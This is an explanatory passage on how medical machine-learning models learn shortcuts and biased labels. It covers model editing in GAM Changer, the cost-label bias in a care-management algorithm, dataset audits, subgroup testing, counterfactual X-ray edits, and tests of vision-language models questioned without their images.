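In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues present GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors edit such curves on a screen. Working with a physician, they edited a model trained on the same pneumonia records. They deleted the effect of asthma. *GAM Changer* (2021), an earlier paper on the program, describes this edit as raising the score for asthma from −0.2 to 0. The model had also given patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, so they raised that end of the age curve to match the risk for slightly younger patients.

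The age edit lowered the model's overall accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 patients in the sample, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two more of them. The small loss shows little more than that the edit hasn't badly damaged the model. Accuracy on the old records is a poor test of an edit like this, since in the invented example, the model that was safer for asthmatics had the lower score.

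The team also edited a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It used the records of 26,564 children, and its label was whether the child had received treatment for sepsis, which directly records a doctor's decision. Wang and colleagues at one point describe the model's score as the risk of dying from sepsis, but the label doesn't record deaths. A child whose sepsis the doctors missed would count as a child who didn't need treatment.

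The predicted risk rose with fever, as a doctor would expect, and levelled off between 100°F and 104°F. But it dipped slightly between 103°F and 104°F, and nothing about the body explains why a child would be safer there. The physician suspected that doctors had first given these children drugs for the fever and waited to see whether they improved. Any sepsis treatment might then have started after the period the label covered. The team flattened the dip because it could have led doctors to think these children were healthier than they were.

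The physician didn't remove every irregularity. The predicted risk also levelled off for children who took 8 to 28 more breaths a minute than is normal for their age. Asthma and a lung infection called bronchiolitis often cause breathing rates in this range without sepsis, so the team used a gentler correction that kept the plateau rather than drawing a straight line through it.

An edited curve replaces a measurement with a medical opinion, and nothing in GAM Changer guarantees that the opinion is right. When Wang and colleagues tried the program with seven data scientists, one participant worried that anyone could add "whatever relationship they want". The participants also disagreed about whether to correct a curve in a model of loan repayments. The program keeps a history of all edits, so others can at least see and reverse them. The researchers planned to follow the sepsis model in a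 large hospital, which would be a much better test than its score on past patients.

### Does a deleted effect come back?

Developers can remove the asthma effect by training the model on all the facts and then setting the asthma curve to zero, or by deleting asthma from the data and retraining. If they retrain without asthma, the model can use other facts in its place. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a fact and retraining will change the curves for related facts.

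The pneumonia records also included wheezing, which is common in asthma. To continue the invented example, suppose that 80 of the 100 asthmatics and 20 of the 900 other patients wheeze, and that wheezing itself doesn't affect the risk of death. Of the 100 patients who wheeze, 4 asthmatics and 2 others die, which is 6%. Among the 900 who don't wheeze, the rate is 9.9%. A model trained without any record of asthma will therefore associate wheezing with lower risk, and it will still recommend sending most of the asthmatics home.

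Setting the asthma curve to zero after training avoids this, because the other curves don't change. But they may already contain part of the asthma effect, which would remain, because training can divide an effect between two facts that usually occur together. The real model already gave a lower risk for chronic lung disease, which many asthmatics might also have in their records. Any pair that included asthma would also need to be set to zero.

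A simple check is to compare the edited model's average prediction for asthmatics with its average for other patients. If asthmatics still score lower, the developers can look for the curves responsible. GAM Changer lists the facts that differ most between the affected patients and everyone else. Its designers included the list to reveal unequal effects on groups such as women, but it would also help developers find these curves.

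Even a complete deletion would leave the predicted risk too low. In the example, it gives asthmatics a risk of about 10%, half of the 20% they would face at home. A doctor who knew the true figure would have to give asthma about +0.8 points. The doctor couldn't get that number from the pneumonia records and would need other studies or clinical judgment. Wang and colleagues call their deletion conservative for this reason and say further experiments are needed.

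The repairs that researchers on the 1990s project considered for their neural networks have similar limits. If they removed the asthma input and retrained, the network would still learn the effect from wheezing. Retraining without any asthmatic patients would prevent that, but the network would then assess asthmatics like everyone else. The researchers also considered changing every asthmatic's label to "died", to reflect the intensive care they had received. A network trained that way would rate asthmatics as high-risk, so they would be admitted, but its output would no longer be a probability of death.

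### Illness that nobody recorded

Treatment affects even outcomes that everyone agrees on, such as death. Many medical labels depend even more on what people did, because a disease enters the records only if somebody looks for it. Discover Magazine's *How Bias Can Creep into Health Care Algorithms and Data* quotes Ziad Obermeyer, a health researcher at the University of California, Berkeley: "We almost never observe the thing that we really care about." The article points out that if doctors and nurses miss a heart attack, a model trained on their records will miss it too.

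Suppose that 10% of both men and women in a clinic have a disease, and that doctors test 80% of the men who have it but only 40% of the women who have it. The records will show the disease in 8% of men and 4% of women. A network trained on these records will predict that women have half the risk. If doctors then use its scores to decide whom to test, they will test even fewer women, and the next records will seem to confirm the prediction.

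Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Administrators want this prediction because hospitals with unusually high rates of return face financial penalties. But some very elderly patients die at home, and because their records show no return, the label doesn't distinguish them from patients who recovered.

### Cost as a measure of illness

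*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, Science, 2019) describes the best-documented case of a misleading label. It examines a commercial program that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Similar commercial programs score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. The main article doesn't identify the type of model, but the fault doesn't depend on it.

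The program's input was a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. At the hospital the researchers studied, patients who scored in the top 3% automatically qualified for the extra help. For other patients above the 55th percentile, their own doctor considered whether they should get it.

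Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who compared the predictions with the label for each race would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues used the patients' medical records to compare their scores with how ill they were. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function showed a similar difference. The gap arose because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest that the causes of the lower spending include difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of doctors, and doctors' prejudices.

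To see how much the label mattered, they trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. In the table, "avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
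| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it had learned to predict, but the differences in performance were modest. A developer who compared only accuracy could have considered the three labels almost interchangeable, even though the share of Black patients nearly doubled.

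The researchers also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the program's predictions covered. That information would not be available when making a prediction, so the results in the table are a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

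Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The doctors judged one patient at a time, but the bias was visible only in a comparison of many patients with the same score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. By their measure, with the original label, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new label reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

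The count of chronic conditions is a better label than cost for this purpose, but it also depends on what people did. A condition counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and patients who see doctors less often have fewer chances of a diagnosis. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than the researchers measured, and the new label misses some of it. The blood tests have less of this problem because they measure the body directly, but results exist only for patients who had the test ordered.

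## Splitting the results by what an expert already knows

Obermeyer and colleagues showed the effect of the cost label by comparing Black and White patients with the same score. They could do this because the hospital recorded race and they had a reason to look at it. A developer with a new dataset might have fifty recorded facts about each patient and no obvious reason to split the results by any particular one.

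The developer can rank the recorded facts by how easily a network could use each one as a shortcut, then score the model separately within the groups an expert considers important, and finally compare it with a baseline built from facts the expert already had. All three checks work on a black-box model.

### Ranking the suspects

A fact such as the name of the hospital can serve as a shortcut only if it predicts the label and the network can infer it from the input. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) present G-AUDIT, a method that measures these two properties, which they call utility and detectability. G-AUDIT examines the data itself, so developers can use it before they train a diagnostic model.

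Utility is the mutual information between an attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain someone is about the label before knowing anything else. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible label and the sum runs over all of them. It is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known.

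In the invented example of hospitals A and B, 22% of all patients had the disease, which gives an entropy of 0.76 bits. The entropy is 0.97 bits within hospital A, where 40% had the disease, and 0.24 bits within hospital B, where 4% did. The average is 0.61 bits, so the hospital's utility is about 0.15 bits, which means that knowing the hospital removes a fifth of the uncertainty about the disease. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust for chance and for the number of categories, so their published figures aren't plain bits.

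Detectability is the mutual information between the true attribute and a network's guess, MI(A;Â). The network is trained to guess the attribute from the input, for example the hospital from the X-ray. Rotating which images are held out of training ensures that every guess comes from a network that never trained on that image.

This measure can mislead when the attribute and the disease are correlated, because a network can guess the attribute by recognising the disease. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Data AUDIT*, the forerunner of G-AUDIT. They left a set of skin images unchanged but recorded an imaginary "artifact" more often for malignant moles than for benign ones. Networks trained to find the artifact did much better than chance because they were recognising the cancers.

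The solution is to count only the information that the guess adds once the label is known:

CMI(Â;A|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y)

The imaginary artifact was undetectable by this measure. G-AUDIT achieves the same thing by training one network on the malignant images and another on the benign ones, so neither network can use the difference between the two kinds of image.

This correction suits a disease that changes how an image looks. It would be a mistake when predicting deaths in intensive care, where the patient's condition causes the outcome. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated among patients in general. Comparing only patients with the same outcome would make the two look related when they aren't, so Drenkow and colleagues omit the correction in such cases. Someone therefore has to know the direction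 of causation before the audit begins.

### Image size and skin cancer

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection with 25,331 training images of skin lesions. The label was whether the lesion was malignant.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
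| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's original dimensions were the most informative attributes and the easiest to detect. An image's pixel count has no bearing on whether a mole is cancerous, but it can indicate which clinic or camera produced the image. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the networks must have recovered the original height from other traces in the image.

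Age is also fairly informative, but a dermatologist would treat it differently because the risk of skin cancer rises with age. A network that picked up signs of age might be using sound evidence. G-AUDIT can't distinguish a useful medical fact from a flaw in the data, and Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgment to domain experts.

Skin colour had a utility of zero, which means only that it didn't predict malignancy in this collection. A network could still do worse on dark skin if it had seen few examples of it, and only a subgroup test would show that.

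The figures don't directly measure how much harm a shortcut could do. To estimate that, the researchers added an artificial, fully visible mark to the images and varied how closely it matched the label. They then tested the trained networks on images where the match was reversed, so that every benign lesion had the mark and no malignant one did. When the mark had the same utility as the year or the image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, and existing skin cancer networks wouldn't necessarily lose that much, because real cues are harder to see than the mark and their link with the disease rarely reverses completely.

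Pavlak and colleagues had audited HAM10000, another collection of skin images, which came from two sites. Of the attributes they considered medically irrelevant, the image's source worried them most, followed by skin type, rulers and purple surgical ink. Other researchers had already written a good deal about the rulers and ink, but Pavlak and colleagues knew of no earlier report that a model could use the source as a shortcut.

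Ranking attributes one at a time can also hide connections between them. Drenkow and colleagues audited 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for language that stigmatises patients. On two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But all the obstetrics patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. Someone who worked at the hospital would know that a network that learned to recognise the specialty could still treat patients differently by sex or race.

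### Chest drains

An audit of the data shows which shortcuts a network could take, but it might not take them. The second check is to examine the model's own results, group by group. The classic example is *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). "Hidden stratification" means that a single label covers several kinds of case, and poor results on some of them don't show in the overall score.

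Their main example was pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. A radiologist looked through the mistakes of an existing network trained on the NIH's chest X-rays and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. A radiologist then recorded, for every pneumothorax in the test set, whether the X-ray showed a drain.

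About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. When it reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% of the time if there wasn't.

Doctors most need help finding untreated pneumothoraces, which can kill, but the network was much worse at finding those. An alert adds little for a patient with a drain, who has already received treatment. A hospital that bought the network because of the 0.87 would be relying mostly on its success with patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

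The three AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC would be the average of 0.94 and 0.77, weighted by group size, or about 0.91. They may have used different comparison patients or slightly different labels for the overall score. The discrepancy probably doesn't change the conclusion, because the gap between the groups is so large.

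A gap alone doesn't prove that the network relied on the drain, since patients with and without drains may differ in other ways. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found better evidence in two collections of chest X-rays, where a network's confidence that a patient had pneumothorax was consistently higher when the image showed a drain. This was true of men and women, and even of patients who had no pneumothorax. The higher scores for patients without the disease are hard to explain unless the network treats the drain, or something that usually accompanies it, as a sign of pneumothorax.

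### Why a group scores badly

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also divided cases into types chosen in advance. They used the hip fracture detector from Adelaide that had kept its AUC of 0.99 in the matching test. It caught 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but 91.1% of those across the neck of the thigh bone (cervical fractures) and 90.0% of those that a radiologist considered subtle. It missed about 12 fractures, of which about 7 were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. The detector did worse on fractures that were rare or hard to see, where a doctor might most want help, and there is no sign that it used a shortcut.

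A low score can also come from bad labels. Each image in MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays, is labelled "normal" or "abnormal". A network's AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. But a radiologist who checked the labels found that only 60% of the cases of degenerative disease had been marked abnormal. Radiologists may have left the disease out of their reports because it is so common. Some of the network's predictions that were counted as errors were probably correct, and some of its training examples had trained it to ignore the disease.

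A network may score worse for women than for men simply because the women in the test set had more of the diseases that are hard to see. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, avoids this problem by sampling the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group, so any remaining gap can't come from a different mix of those findings. The study also finds that a model with good average accuracy can fail on an individual diagnosis, so splitting results by diagnosis is worthwhile even when nobody suspects a difference between groups of people.

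### Choosing the best model on average

Hospitals often have to choose between several models, and they might reasonably expect the one that performs best elsewhere to perform best on their own patients. Earlier comparisons of many models supported this, since those that were more accurate on data like their training data also tended to be more accurate on data from new sources. Some researchers took this pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts were rare.

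Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that an average can hide the opposite pattern in a subgroup. In an invented example, a new hospital tests two models on 700 ordinary patients and 300 unusual ones. Model X is right for 95% of the ordinary patients and 60% of the unusual ones, which makes 845 correct answers. Model Y is right for 85% and 70%, which makes 805. If the hospital compared only the totals, it would choose X, although Y is more accurate for the unusual patients.

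The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), searched for such groups with an algorithm called OODSelect. They trained between several hundred and several thousand models for each task and recorded which examples from the new setting each model got right. The algorithm then looked for a set of S examples that made this correlation as low as possible:

corr(accuracy in the original setting, accuracy on the chosen examples)

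A strongly negative value means that models that did better in the original setting tended to do worse on the chosen examples. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the algorithm gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty if their total differs from S.

The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections of images to detect abnormalities, then tested on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. The correlation across the fifth collection was 0.86, which fits the usual pattern. But OODSelect found 55,000 of those images, about three-quarters, on which the correlation was −0.60. In a collection of wildlife photographs, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a selected subset of about a sixth of the images. That subset included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the remaining images looked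 more like the training pictures, with the animal in the centre and in daylight.

In the paper, the largest sets with a correlation below −0.3 range from 6% of the new data for a collection of drawings and photographs to 75% for the chest X-rays. A correlation of −0.3 across 1,800 models is a modest tendency and doesn't mean that the top model comes last. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* therefore overstates the result when it reports that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data.

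The algorithm also chose the images for their negative correlation, so finding one is less surprising than it would be in a group that a doctor had named beforehand. To guard against chance, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. They also found that random sets of the same size kept the positive correlation, and that the images most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. These checks make luck an unlikely explanation, but they didn't test whether the pattern would hold for new patients.

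A radiologist would also find the group hard to recognise. The label "pleural other", which covers various conditions of the lining of the lungs, applied to 68% of the chosen X-rays and 61% of the whole collection. The difference is a clue about where the models fail, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide which patients to exclude. It could still compare the candidate models on its own patients, diagnosis by diagnosis, before choosing one.

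### Tumour grade as a rival

Cancer treatment increasingly depends on biomarkers, measurable features of a tumour such as a mutation in a particular gene. Finding them usually requires a molecular test. Hoping to save time and money, several groups have trained networks to predict biomarkers from microscope images of stained tissue, which pathologists already prepare.

In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues examined how these networks succeed. The study appeared in Nature Biomedical Engineering in 2026 and covered 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* (2026). They found that biomarkers in the training data were strongly linked with one another and with features that pathologists already record,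 so a network could predict one biomarker by recognising another.

A mutation in the gene BRAF, for example, often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. Suppose, using invented figures, that 150 of 1,000 bowel tumours have MSI, and that the BRAF mutation is present in 60 of these and in 51 of the other 850. A network that recognises only MSI would have an AUC of about 0.72 for the mutation, without having learned anything about BRAF. If doctors relied on it, they would miss 51 of the 111 mutations, all in patients without MSI. Within either group, its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

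Dawood and colleagues split the results of real networks this way. Accuracy fell substantially when they looked only at high-grade breast cancers or only at tumours with MSI, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. Grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks under the microscope. The Pathologist adds that performance also depended on the total number of mutations in a tumour.

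The fall has two possible explanations, and they can both be true. The network may have taken a shortcut by learning to recognise high-grade tumours because they often carry the biomarker. But if the mutation itself makes a tumour more abnormal, the tumour's grade is legitimate evidence of the mutation. Comparing only tumours of the same grade would then remove some of the real signal, and even a sound network would score lower. A cancer biologist may sometimes be able to say which explanation is more likely for a given gene.

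A doctor already knows the grade, so she needs to know what the networks add to it. The researchers therefore compared the networks with a baseline that used grade alone. On certain tasks, the networks scored just over 80% and the baseline around 75%.

The University of Warwick calls these "accuracy scores" but doesn't specify the metric. If they are AUCs, where guessing scores 50%, grade alone achieves most of the network's improvement over guessing. If they are the share of tumours classified correctly, the 75% could be much less impressive, because a program that always answers "no mutation" is right 75% of the time when three-quarters of tumours lack the mutation. In both cases, the network scores about five percentage points higher than grade alone. The comparison covers only some of the tasks, so it doesn't show that every biomarker network adds so little.

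A five-point advantage might justify using a network to decide which samples to test first. The researchers accept uses of that kind, but they don't think the networks are ready to replace molecular tests. One of them, Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, argues that a model that adds no information beyond the grade has only automated a shortcut.

### Aftershocks and random numbers

Zech and colleagues' baseline, which predicted pneumonia from the hospital alone, also performed nearly as well as the network. In both this study and the biomarker study, the researchers chose the baseline to challenge the network. Developers can make an ordinary result look impressive by choosing a weak baseline.

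A well-known dispute in seismology was about this choice. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where aftershocks would occur, based on how an earthquake had changed the stress in the surrounding rock. The network learned from more than 131,000 pairs of a main earthquake and an aftershock. Its AUC on separate data was 0.849, compared with 0.583 for the baseline, a standard measure in aftershock studies called the Coulomb failure stress change.

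Mignan and Broccardo replied in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (2019). They matched the AUC of the network, which had 13,451 adjustable parameters, using a logistic regression with two. Its inputs were the distance from the part of the fault that had broken and the average amount by which that part had slipped. These inputs reflect what seismologists have long known, that aftershocks cluster near the fault and that bigger earthquakes produce more of them.

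The original paper had already reported that each of three basic measures of stress accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the network's predictions. DeVries and colleagues presented this as a physical insight the network had helped them find. That is a reasonable use of a network. Mignan and Broccardo's result doesn't refute the insight, but it does undermine the idea that the high AUC showed a need for deep learning, since the improvement was large because the network was compared with a measure that performed badly on this task.

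When no rival formula exists, researchers can build a baseline by removing the expert knowledge from the inputs. Chuang and Keiser did this in a 2018 comment in Science. Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues had trained a model to predict the yield of a chemical reaction from calculated properties of its ingredients. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but this check works equally well for neural networks. Chuang and Keiser replaced each ingredient's chemical properties with random numbers and retrained the model. The original tests could not distinguish the model with chemical information from the one without it.

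This happened because the experiment had combined a few dozen ingredients in almost every possible way, so an ingredient in the test data had nearly always appeared in the training data too, in other combinations. A fixed set of random numbers for each ingredient was enough to identify it, so the model could learn that reactions with a particular ingredient usually go well without any information about its chemistry.

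Chemists want predictions about ingredients that nobody has tried, and labels that only identify the ingredients should be useless there. The original team replied that the chemical model did significantly better than the random one outside the range of its training data. If so, the model had learned some chemistry, but the ordinary test couldn't have shown it. The control is easy to run, and developers can use it whenever the inputs are supposed to carry scientific meaning.

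### Small groups and missing records

These comparisons become less reliable as the groups get smaller. Suppose a model's true AUC is 0.80 and a hospital tests it on a subgroup with 10 diseased and 90 healthy patients. The measured AUC could easily be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.97, by a standard formula. With ten times as many patients, the range shrinks to about 0.75 to 0.85. The hip study had only 38 subtle fractures, and the detector missed about four. Two fewer misses would have raised its sensitivity from 90% to 95%.

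Splitting the results by several facts at once leaves fewer patients in each group. Five hospitals, two sexes and four age bands produce 40 groups, many of them tiny. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model performs equally well in 20 groups and a developer tests each at the usual 5% level, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear significantly different. An expert can avoid many of these false alarms by naming a few important groups before seeing the results. A suspicious result in any other group needs to be confirmed on new patients.

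More basically, developers can't split results by something nobody recorded. The labels in the NIH collection didn't mention chest drains, so no automatic comparison of recorded facts would have found them. G-AUDIT has the same limitation. Drenkow and colleagues didn't include ink or rulers among the attributes they audited in ISIC 2019, so neither could appear in the ranking.

Experts can add the missing facts by listing the important types of case in advance and labelling them in the test set. This takes them a lot of time, and they can list only the types they think of. They can also look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but a dangerous type of case may be so rare that only one or two examples appear.

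Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to automate part of the search. They sorted the X-rays into clusters of similar images, using the numbers that the network computes just before its final output. They then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For pneumothorax, 17% of images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one. A radiologist shown the two clusters side by side would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The method failed on MURA because the clusters contained similar proportions of metal hardware (29% and 26%) and of degenerative disease (12% and 8%).

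*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason clustering can fail. Training encourages a network to discard variation that doesn't help with its task, such as small differences in how a machine captured the image. Those differences may still cause errors while leaving little trace in the numbers used for clustering. The drains may have been easy to find because the network was using them.

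Automated searches also have to balance missed shortcuts against false alarms. Cajas and colleagues tested twelve of their detection methods on artificial data. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated false alarms, but that rule would also have missed a weak signal they planted, which only five methods detected.

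## Changing or withholding the evidence

Splitting the results compares different patients. A more direct way to test whether a network relies on a cue, such as a chest drain, is to run it on the same X-ray before and after changing only that cue.

If f(x) is the model's output for an input x, and x′ is the same input with only the cue changed, the measured effect is:

f(x′) − f(x)

Suppose a network gives a healthy patient's X-ray a score of 0.30 for a collapsed lung, and 0.55 after somebody adds a drain to the image. The drain's effect on the score for that X-ray is 0.25. Testers usually average the effect over many images.

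Testers can also remove the cue from a positive case, but the score may barely change if the collapsed lung is obvious enough to keep it high. The same network could still give false alarms for healthy patients with drains, so it's worth both removing the cue from positive cases and adding it to negative ones. Swapping the cue between a positive and a negative case does both at once, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on COVID-19 X-rays. Any alteration may shift the score, so testers need a control, such as a change of the same size elsewhere in the image. Finally, they can withhold the evidence altogether and see how well the model does.

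### Adding a disease to a healthy X-ray

A metal marker can be erased with an image editor, but drawing a convincing disease is much harder. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) present a program that draws one from a short written instruction such as "right upper lobe mass". They used it to look for a shortcut in which a network treats one disease as a cue for another. Very sick patients often have several diseases, so a network trained to detect many diseases could learn to raise all its scores whenever it detects one.

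RoentMod compresses an X-ray into a smaller grid of numbers and adds random noise. A network trained on X-rays and their reports then removes the noise in small steps, guided by the instruction, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. Adding more noise allows a larger change but preserves less of the patient's anatomy. Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod from two existing programs without further training.

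To check the results, the researchers edited 100 X-rays with no recorded disease, making eight versions of each that were meant to show different diseases. Two radiologists each read 400 of the 800 images without knowing the editing instructions. They judged 93% of the images realistic. Six of the eight diseases appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that were supposed to show them. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared in only 76% and 70%, so the researchers dropped them.

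They then tested four existing models on pairs of X-rays, a healthy original and a copy with one added disease. They converted each score to a percentile of that model's scores for the whole collection, because the models use different scales. In every model, adding one disease changed the scores for all the others. For example, adding pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) changed the score for hernia. The model called Ark+ relied least on such shortcuts, but an added lung mass still raised its other scores by 20 to 58 percentile points.

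### What else the edit changed

These results are evidence of a shortcut only if the edit added one disease and nothing else. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images edited to show oedema, which makes medical sense because heart trouble often causes oedema. But they also saw one in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show each of the other diseases. If a model's score for an enlarged heart rises after RoentMod adds a hernia, the model may have correctly detected an enlarged heart. Cooke and colleagues therefore compared the models' scores with how often the radiologists had seen each disease.

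Editing can also leave artefacts. RoentMod redraws the whole image, and the researchers acknowledge that it may make changes no reader can see. Two of the four models tended to report oedema in edited X-rays whichever disease RoentMod had added. They could be using a shortcut or reacting to traces of the editing. A useful control would be putting healthy X-rays through the program without adding a disease, since any change in the scores would then come from the editing itself. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger for one of the other models, whose attribution maps highlighted the added disease even when the model was scoring a different one.

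An edit can create a case that could not occur. If a tester changes a patient's recorded sex from female to male but leaves a pregnancy in the record, the model's output is little evidence of how it behaves on real patients. Similarly, an edited X-ray might show a greatly enlarged heart that takes no space from the lungs.

A radiologist can reject impossible images and list what else has changed. She can also judge how the model's answer ought to change. In physics or engineering, this sometimes follows from a scientific law. Reviewers shouldn't know the instruction, because a reader who expects a hernia is more likely to see one. They need to read some of the same images, since experts disagree. In this study, the two radiologists agreed less about oedema and emphysema, which are hard to identify on any chest X-ray. Expert review can't detect invisible traces, so testers still need control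 edits.

### Retraining on edited X-rays

Cooke and colleagues also used the program to train a new model on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH and 136,000 synthetic ones. The table compares the new model's AUC with that of an existing model trained only on NIH X-rays. PadChest is an external collection from a hospital in Alicante, Spain.

| Disease | NIH, real only | NIH, with synthetic | PadChest, real only | PadChest, with synthetic |
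|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

Unrelated diseases also affected the new model's scores much less. But apart from hernia, the improvement was much smaller in Spain, and the AUC for lung masses fell slightly. It's also hard to know how much of the improvement came from removing shortcuts, because the image generator had been trained on a large Boston collection and so added information that the NIH-only model lacked.

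Retraining also introduced a new error. Every edit added exactly one disease, so the new model tended to underestimate other diseases once it had detected one. The researchers suggest adding several diseases to some of the images.

### Questions without their pictures

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question, so testers can withhold the image and still get an answer. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mirage* with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Live Science reports in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate* that they tested 12 models.

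The researchers wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, including brain scans, birds, satellite pictures and handwriting, and sent them to the models without images. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both listed supposedly visible details.

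Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanomas, more often than normal results. The requests falsely stated that an image was attached, so these results are most relevant to failures such as an unnoticed upload error.

Next, they gave four models six public benchmarks, with and without the images. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Three benchmarks were medical and three covered general subjects or video. The researchers defined a "mirage score":

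mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The models' mirage scores averaged 70% to 80%, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. Guessing inflates these scores somewhat. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, a mirage score of 71%. With five options per question, random guessing would get 20%. If only the marks above 20% count, GPT-5.1 still kept a large share of them (57%) without images.

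The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the large multimodal models they compared and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average. This shows that the wording and structure of the questions reveal many of the answers. The score isn't evidence of medical skill, because the model had trained on questions from the same source and the radiologists presumably had not.

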